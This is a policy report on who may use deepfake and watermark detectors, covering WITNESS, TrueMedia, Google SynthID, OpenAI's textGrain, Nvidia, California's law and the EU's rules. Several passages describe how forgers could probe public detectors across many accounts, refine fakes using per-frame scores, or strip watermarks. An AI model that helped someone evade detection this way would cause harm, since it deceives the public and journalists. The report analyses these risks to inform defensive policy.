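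*How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes the pilot. The Force had 15 teams with about 40 experts in video, images, audio or local context. They looked at dozens of clips and investigated six in depth, four of them audio. Newsrooms apply through an online form, and WITNESS gives priority to those with few resources, so it is less likely to take a request from The New York Times. According to the guide, capacity is limited.

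Access to better tools can help when public detectors disagree, as a case from Mexico shows. A viral picture appeared to show Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president, with the drug lord known as El Chapo. Journalists ran the picture and an apparent original through several public detectors, which gave conflicting answers, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's tools showed that the viral picture was a fake, as anlen (2025) reports in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*.

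The Force often can't reach an answer, though. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* covers about two years of cases and reports that the detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of them. Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. Cases from Africa made up 30%, those from Asia and Europe 28% each, and those from Latin America 14%. Common problems included heavy compression, background noise and speech or faces unlike those in the training data. In a third of the cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts that posted the item.

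These numbers are small. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* mentions more than 40 real cases, and the percentages in the overview fit a total of 36, which would mean 13 failures. The 36% is also not a general error rate for detectors, because people send the Force items they couldn't resolve themselves, and an expert who reports "no reliable result" has avoided a false verdict like the one in Myanmar. The 36% does show that moving a case up the trust chain won't help much if the file has lost its traces on the way. For example, the Force received an alleged recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, as a recording of another device playing it.

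Human experts sometimes corrected or supplemented the detection tools. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a detector that flagged a video used as evidence in a court case against protesters in Georgia. The experts realised that the tool had reacted to blurring and a red circle that someone had added to highlight part of the picture. In the Morales case, a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker helped to confirm that the recording was authentic. But experts also said several times that they didn't know the local language or context and had to rely on the tools alone. Sending a case to the best laboratory may therefore exclude the people best able to judge it, who know the language and context.

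The Force also departs from the paper's advice to reveal as little as possible to forgers. GIJN quotes shirin anlen, who manages the project, as saying that the team shares as much of its analysis as it can and lets journalists use it however they like. Fact-checkers increasingly ask for detailed evidence, because a bare verdict no longer persuades their readers. Forgers presumably learn little from a few dozen cases in two years, but a much larger service would reveal far more.

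### TrueMedia.org opens up

TrueMedia.org, a Seattle nonprofit, took the opposite approach. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, founded it to catch political deepfakes in the 2024 elections, and it analysed more than 60,000 items in less than a year. The technology news site GeekWire reported in January 2024 that the group planned to serve journalists, fact-checkers and online influencers first and the public later.

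Access was loose even in the first stage. Help Net Security's *TrueMedia.org introduces deepfake detection tool* lists government officials and campaign staff among the early users, along with reporters, universities and nonprofits. Campaign staff need to check attacks on their candidate, but some might also want to know whether their own video would pass the detector. *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024) announced that TrueMedia.org had opened the tool to everyone on 18 September 2024. Etzioni said in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* that users no longer even needed an account, which made it much harder to limit how often one person could test a fake.

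The service closed on 13 January 2025. Two weeks later, TrueMedia made its detection models and the website's code available to anyone, including for commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). In nine months, it had gone from limiting access to approved users to the highest level of exposure in the 2021 paper.

The dilemma should have shown up here if it were easy to observe, but it didn't. Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service contributed to the decision to close. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a company, but that didn't fit its charter, and the end of the election year seemed a natural place to stop. Neither he nor the closure notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), mentions forgers learning to get past the tool.

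This is only weak evidence against the dilemma. The public service lasted less than four months, and Etzioni said that the expected flood of disinformation hadn't come, so few forgers may have bothered to attack it. An attack would also have been hard to spot, because someone who uploads ten versions of a fake and keeps the one that passes looks much like a worried voter. To measure the effect of wider access, someone would have to compare how TrueMedia's detectors and similar secret ones performed on new fakes before and after the public opening and the code release. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy caused by new generators could be mistaken for evasion.

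TrueMedia's closure supports the paper's point about funding. TrueMedia had one main backer, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, and a team of about 15 that included volunteers and interns. Newsrooms that relied on it got six days' notice. They could in theory run the released models themselves, but few have the staff to keep the models up to date.

Georgetown University took over the project in 2025. According to TrueMedia's *How It Works*, it is relaunching the service as a closed trial with a waiting list, in which several detectors check images and audio and a human forensics team reviews the results. This is close to what Leibowicz and colleagues proposed, except that forgers can still download the 2024 models. Georgetown, Northwestern and WITNESS each set their own admission rules, so an applicant rejected by one can only try another.

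## How have companies and lawmakers settled access since?

Unlike the vetted services at Georgetown, Northwestern and WITNESS, Google and OpenAI mark the media their own generators produce and let almost anyone check for the mark. Leibowicz and colleagues recommended such marking in 2021, under the heading "Play offense", because it would leave defenders with fewer fakes to hunt for.

### Marking media at the source

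"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" proposed that, ideally, every tool that makes synthetic media would add a signature, watermark or similar mark to its output. Most people who make fakes use consumer tools, so the companies that build and distribute those tools have the most influence. App stores could require the tools they sell to add a mark. The paper predicted that this would defeat Propagandist Paul and Bully Bob but not Nation-state Nancy, and argued that it was still worthwhile. It also warned that marking could endanger journalists and human rights defenders, as it might if a mark could lead back to the person who made a video.

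SynthID, Google's watermark, has spread through agreements between companies. Nvidia began using it in 2025, and OpenAI and the Korean company Kakao have followed. Apple is due to use it for media made with its own AI, but this doesn't require every app it sells to add a mark.

A planted mark is easier to find than an artifact because the defender chooses what to look for. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, is an example. A language model writes by repeatedly giving each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a likelihood and then picking one at random. According to OpenAI, textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of likelihoods, which average out to the original ones, and a secret key selects the set to use at each step. A detector with the same key checks whether the text follows the key's pattern more often than it would by chance.

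As a simplified example, suppose the key favours half of the plausible tokens at each step. Ordinary text will match the key about 50% of the time. If marked text matches it 60% of the time, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about 120 matches, and ordinary text reaches that many by chance only about 0.3% of the time. In a passage of 50 tokens, 60% is only 30 matches, which ordinary text reaches about 10% of the time. Short passages are therefore hard to check, and so are code and exact factual answers, where the model has few plausible tokens to choose from.

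An artifact detector has no key to compare against, so it has to learn a generator's traces from examples, and the next generator may leave different ones. A watermark doesn't get harder to detect as pictures become more realistic, as long as the company keeps adding it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports Google DeepMind's results for the version of SynthID offered to partners. The detector found 99.72% of the marks under worst-case alterations, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method found 83.37%. These are Google's own tests, and they don't cover detecting AI-generated images that never had a mark.

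### What a missing mark means

The editor with the bribery video learns little if a watermark detector finds no mark. Some generators don't add one. The forger may also have used a version of a generator released before the company started marking its output, or heavy compression or editing may have destroyed the mark.

Suppose half of the suspicious videos an editor receives are synthetic, 60% of the synthetic ones carry a mark, and the detector never misses a mark. Out of 100 videos, it flags 30. Of the 70 it passes, 20 (29%) are synthetic. That is lower than the original 50%, but the calculation assumes that forgers choose generators the same way everybody else does. If the people who make political fakes avoid generators that add marks, the share rises back towards 50%.

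Google has been inconsistent about what a negative result means. On the SynthID Detector site, it tells users that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. But on its help page for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, it states that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the item. Further down the same page, Google acknowledges that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-generated image after someone photographed it on a screen. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI is more careful, saying that its tool will not draw a definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

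Even when a mark is present, it shows only that one of OpenAI's tools probably processed the file, not how much the tool changed, according to the company. A genuine photograph retouched with AI can carry the same mark as an AI-generated image.

### Who can use the companies' detectors

| Tool | What it looks for | Who can use it | Closest exposure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in, up to a daily limit | Open access queries, but capped |
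| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks, and provenance metadata | Anyone who signs in, up to a daily limit | Open access queries, but capped |
| OpenAI's verification site and API | OpenAI's SynthID marks and provenance metadata | Anyone, with usage limits on the API | Open access queries |
| OpenAI's text detector | textGrain marks | Approved research institutions | Controlled access service |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, demo | Artifacts | Anyone, possibly with rate limits | Open access queries |
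| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, download | Artifacts | Members of a private access programme | Public trained model, but only for approved users |

Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, opened public checkers for their own marks in the summer of 2026. According to the EBU, Reuters tested Meta's checker in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

### Google opens SynthID Detector in stages

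Google first used its watermark detector internally. In May 2025 it announced a detection website for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Six months later, anyone could check an image by uploading it to Gemini, Google's AI assistant (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Video checks followed in December. Google then added image checks to its search engine and planned to add them to the Chrome browser (Search Engine Journal, *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*). It also launched a detection API, at first only for a group of trusted partners.

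Google opened the SynthID Detector site to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed that there is no other way to log in (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The terms ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The result is either "detected" or "not detected", and for video and audio the site also shows which segments carry the mark. Google describes the tool on the site as "not a general AI detector".

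Google seems to have moved gradually from controlled access to open queries, but this isn't evidence that it accepted the detection dilemma and later changed its mind. Kohli presented the waiting list as an early stage before a broader release, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a period of testing and feedback. Neither gives security as the reason for restricting access. Daily limits would slow a forger, but they also reduce computing costs.

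Daily limits on checks wouldn't slow a well-organised forger much. Gemini allows about ten checks each for images, video and audio in any 24 hours, so someone with 100 accounts could check about 1,000 versions of an image in a day. Google says people make about a million checks a day across its tools, so the forger's 1,000 would be about 0.1% of the total.

### OpenAI opens image checks but restricts text checks

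OpenAI opened its image checker on 19 May 2026 and added audio and an API on 31 July. Checks are free, and organisations can apply for a higher API limit if they work on newsroom verification, fact-checking, provenance research or regulatory oversight. Businesses that want to prevent fraud don't qualify. This system resembles the tiers that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed, except that approved users get more checks rather than a stronger detector.

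OpenAI is far more restrictive with text. In October it began watermarking what ChatGPT writes for users in the EU, and it lets API customers anywhere turn the watermark on. But only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. Even customers who add the watermark to their own text need separate approval to check for it. A newsroom can therefore get extra checks for a suspicious photograph but none for a suspicious letter. OpenAI gives no security reason for these limits, but says access may change as it learns more and improves the technology.

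One reason for caution is that the detector missed many watermarked answers in OpenAI's test. OpenAI wrote 500 English prompts and translated them into the other 23 official languages of the EU. When the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text, it recognised 69.0% of the watermarked answers in Spanish, the highest rate, and 42.2% in Romanian, the lowest. If one passage in ten carried the watermark, most flags would still be correct, about 88% in Spanish and 82% in Romanian.

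These rates are from before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in languages that scored below 60%, which raised their rates. The stronger watermark may make a model's answers to the same prompt vary less, since OpenAI describes a trade-off between that variety and how detectable the watermark is. The differences between languages also add to the problem of detection equity, because a Romanian newsroom would start with a weaker tool than a Spanish one even if OpenAI gave every newsroom in Europe the same access.

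### Nvidia offers a demo and a restricted download

Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector is an artifact detector, so the 2021 argument applies to it. It analyses statistical traces in a video and gives every frame a score from 0 (real) to 1 (synthetic). Anyone can try the demo on files of up to 100 MB, though Nvidia says on its *synthetic-video-detector* page that it may limit the rate of requests. Users have to join a private access programme to run the detector on their own computers. Broadcasters can also get it through other companies' products, including one from the streaming company Wowza that works without an internet connection.

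Nvidia gives no security reason for restricting the download, and the arrangement would be an odd way to provide security. A forger can test a fake on the demo and use the score for each frame to see where the fake needs more work. Approved users receive a copy that Nvidia may find hard to take back if it leaks. A controlled access service would largely avoid both problems. But Nvidia's approach lets a newsroom check confidential footage without sending the file to anyone.

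The accuracy figures are difficult to compare. Nvidia's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), which describes the April version, reports 85.64% on a test of 4,000 videos. Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform* gives later company figures of up to 92% on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50% compression. By September, Nvidia (2026) reported 99.3% for video generated from text and 97.7% for video generated from an image, but gave no breakdown by compression.

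The September figures may count only how many synthetic videos the detector caught. If so, a detector that flagged every video would score 100%. The figures omit the false-alarm rate, which probably matters here because Nvidia says it deliberately made the detector more prone to false positives than to false negatives, to "prioritize safety". That may suit a platform that sends flagged videos to human reviewers, but it is a poor choice for a group trying to show that footage of an atrocity is genuine.

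### Does the dilemma apply to watermark detectors?

The dilemma applies to watermark detectors to some extent. Anyone who can query one can alter a marked file and check whether the mark is still there. OpenAI advises its customers to run much the same test for honest reasons, checking whether the signals in sample files survive editing and conversion. The EBU reports that internet users have already made tools that they claim remove SynthID marks.

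But openness is less risky for watermark detectors than for artifact detectors, partly because watermark detectors use a secret key. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source technology, and it can publish the method without publishing the key.

A forger also gains less by defeating a watermark detector than by defeating an artifact detector. Passing an artifact detector is evidence that a fake is real, whereas a missing watermark doesn't distinguish a fake from other unmarked media, real or synthetic, and an artifact detector may still catch it. Hiding the watermark detector would hardly hinder Nancy, who can run a generator that adds no mark. Public checks are most useful against people like Bob, who use whatever app is popular and don't try to remove the watermark.

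This defence of openness depends on people knowing that a missing watermark proves nothing. If the editor's readers take "not detected" to mean "real", a mistake that Google's help page encourages, removing a watermark becomes well worth the effort.

Open access also helps attackers who run genuine media through an AI tool so that a detector will correctly flag the copy, a tactic Young and colleagues describe. Restricting the detector would make this tactic less convincing, but it would also stop honest people from checking media.

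### California requires public access

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires the AI companies it covers to offer a free public tool that lets people assess whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*). The requirement doesn't cover text. The tool must accept uploads or links and have an API.

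A company may reasonably limit access to its detector if it can show a danger to "the security or integrity of its GenAI system". This exception is narrow because it protects the generator and does not mention the detector. A forger who tests 1,000 versions of a fake weakens the detector but may not harm the generator. A company could argue that the watermark is part of the generator, so attacks on the watermark threaten the generator's integrity. It would still have to demonstrate the risk, and TrueMedia's experience suggests that a forger's queries are hard to tell from a worried voter's.

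Other parts of the law make forgers harder to catch. The API makes it easier to automate repeated tests. The company also may not collect or retain personal information from the tool's users, except contact details they choose to leave with feedback, or keep uploads for longer than it needs to comply. These rules sensibly protect users such as a journalist with a sensitive file, but the 2021 proposal relied on owners knowing who their users were and watching what they did. An owner who can't do either will struggle to notice that 50 accounts belong to one forger. If Google relies on SynthID Detector to comply with the law, the site's compulsory sign-in may also conflict with the privacy rule.

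The law's effect is hard to judge. Google and OpenAI both opened image checks before August 2026, but the requirement had been enacted by May 2025, so they had time to prepare for it.

### The EU requires marks in text

The EU's influence is clearer, because OpenAI says it watermarks ChatGPT's text there to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and several other major AI companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary agreement on how to meet the Act's requirements. The Code exempts code snippets and outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so a fake quotation or a short social media post can go unmarked.

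OpenAI says its restricted text detector is consistent with its commitments under the Code. For now, people in the EU are reading text with a hidden mark that their newspapers, schools and fact-checkers cannot check.

### Was the 2021 forecast wrong?

Leibowicz and colleagues thought regulation was unlikely to succeed in requiring a "detector exposure protocol", meaning rules about how widely developers share their detectors. California now requires public access to one kind of detector, so the forecast, taken literally, has failed.

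The paper's underlying comparison with encryption has held up better. Once people have a copy of a program, a government can do little to stop them from sharing it. California has attempted something much easier, requiring a limited number of well-known companies to open a tool to the public. It has not tried to keep any detector from forgers.

The law also doesn't cover general artifact detectors, because it concerns only content that a company's own system has made or altered. It doesn't require Nvidia to open its download to everyone, and it wouldn't have stopped TrueMedia from giving its models away.
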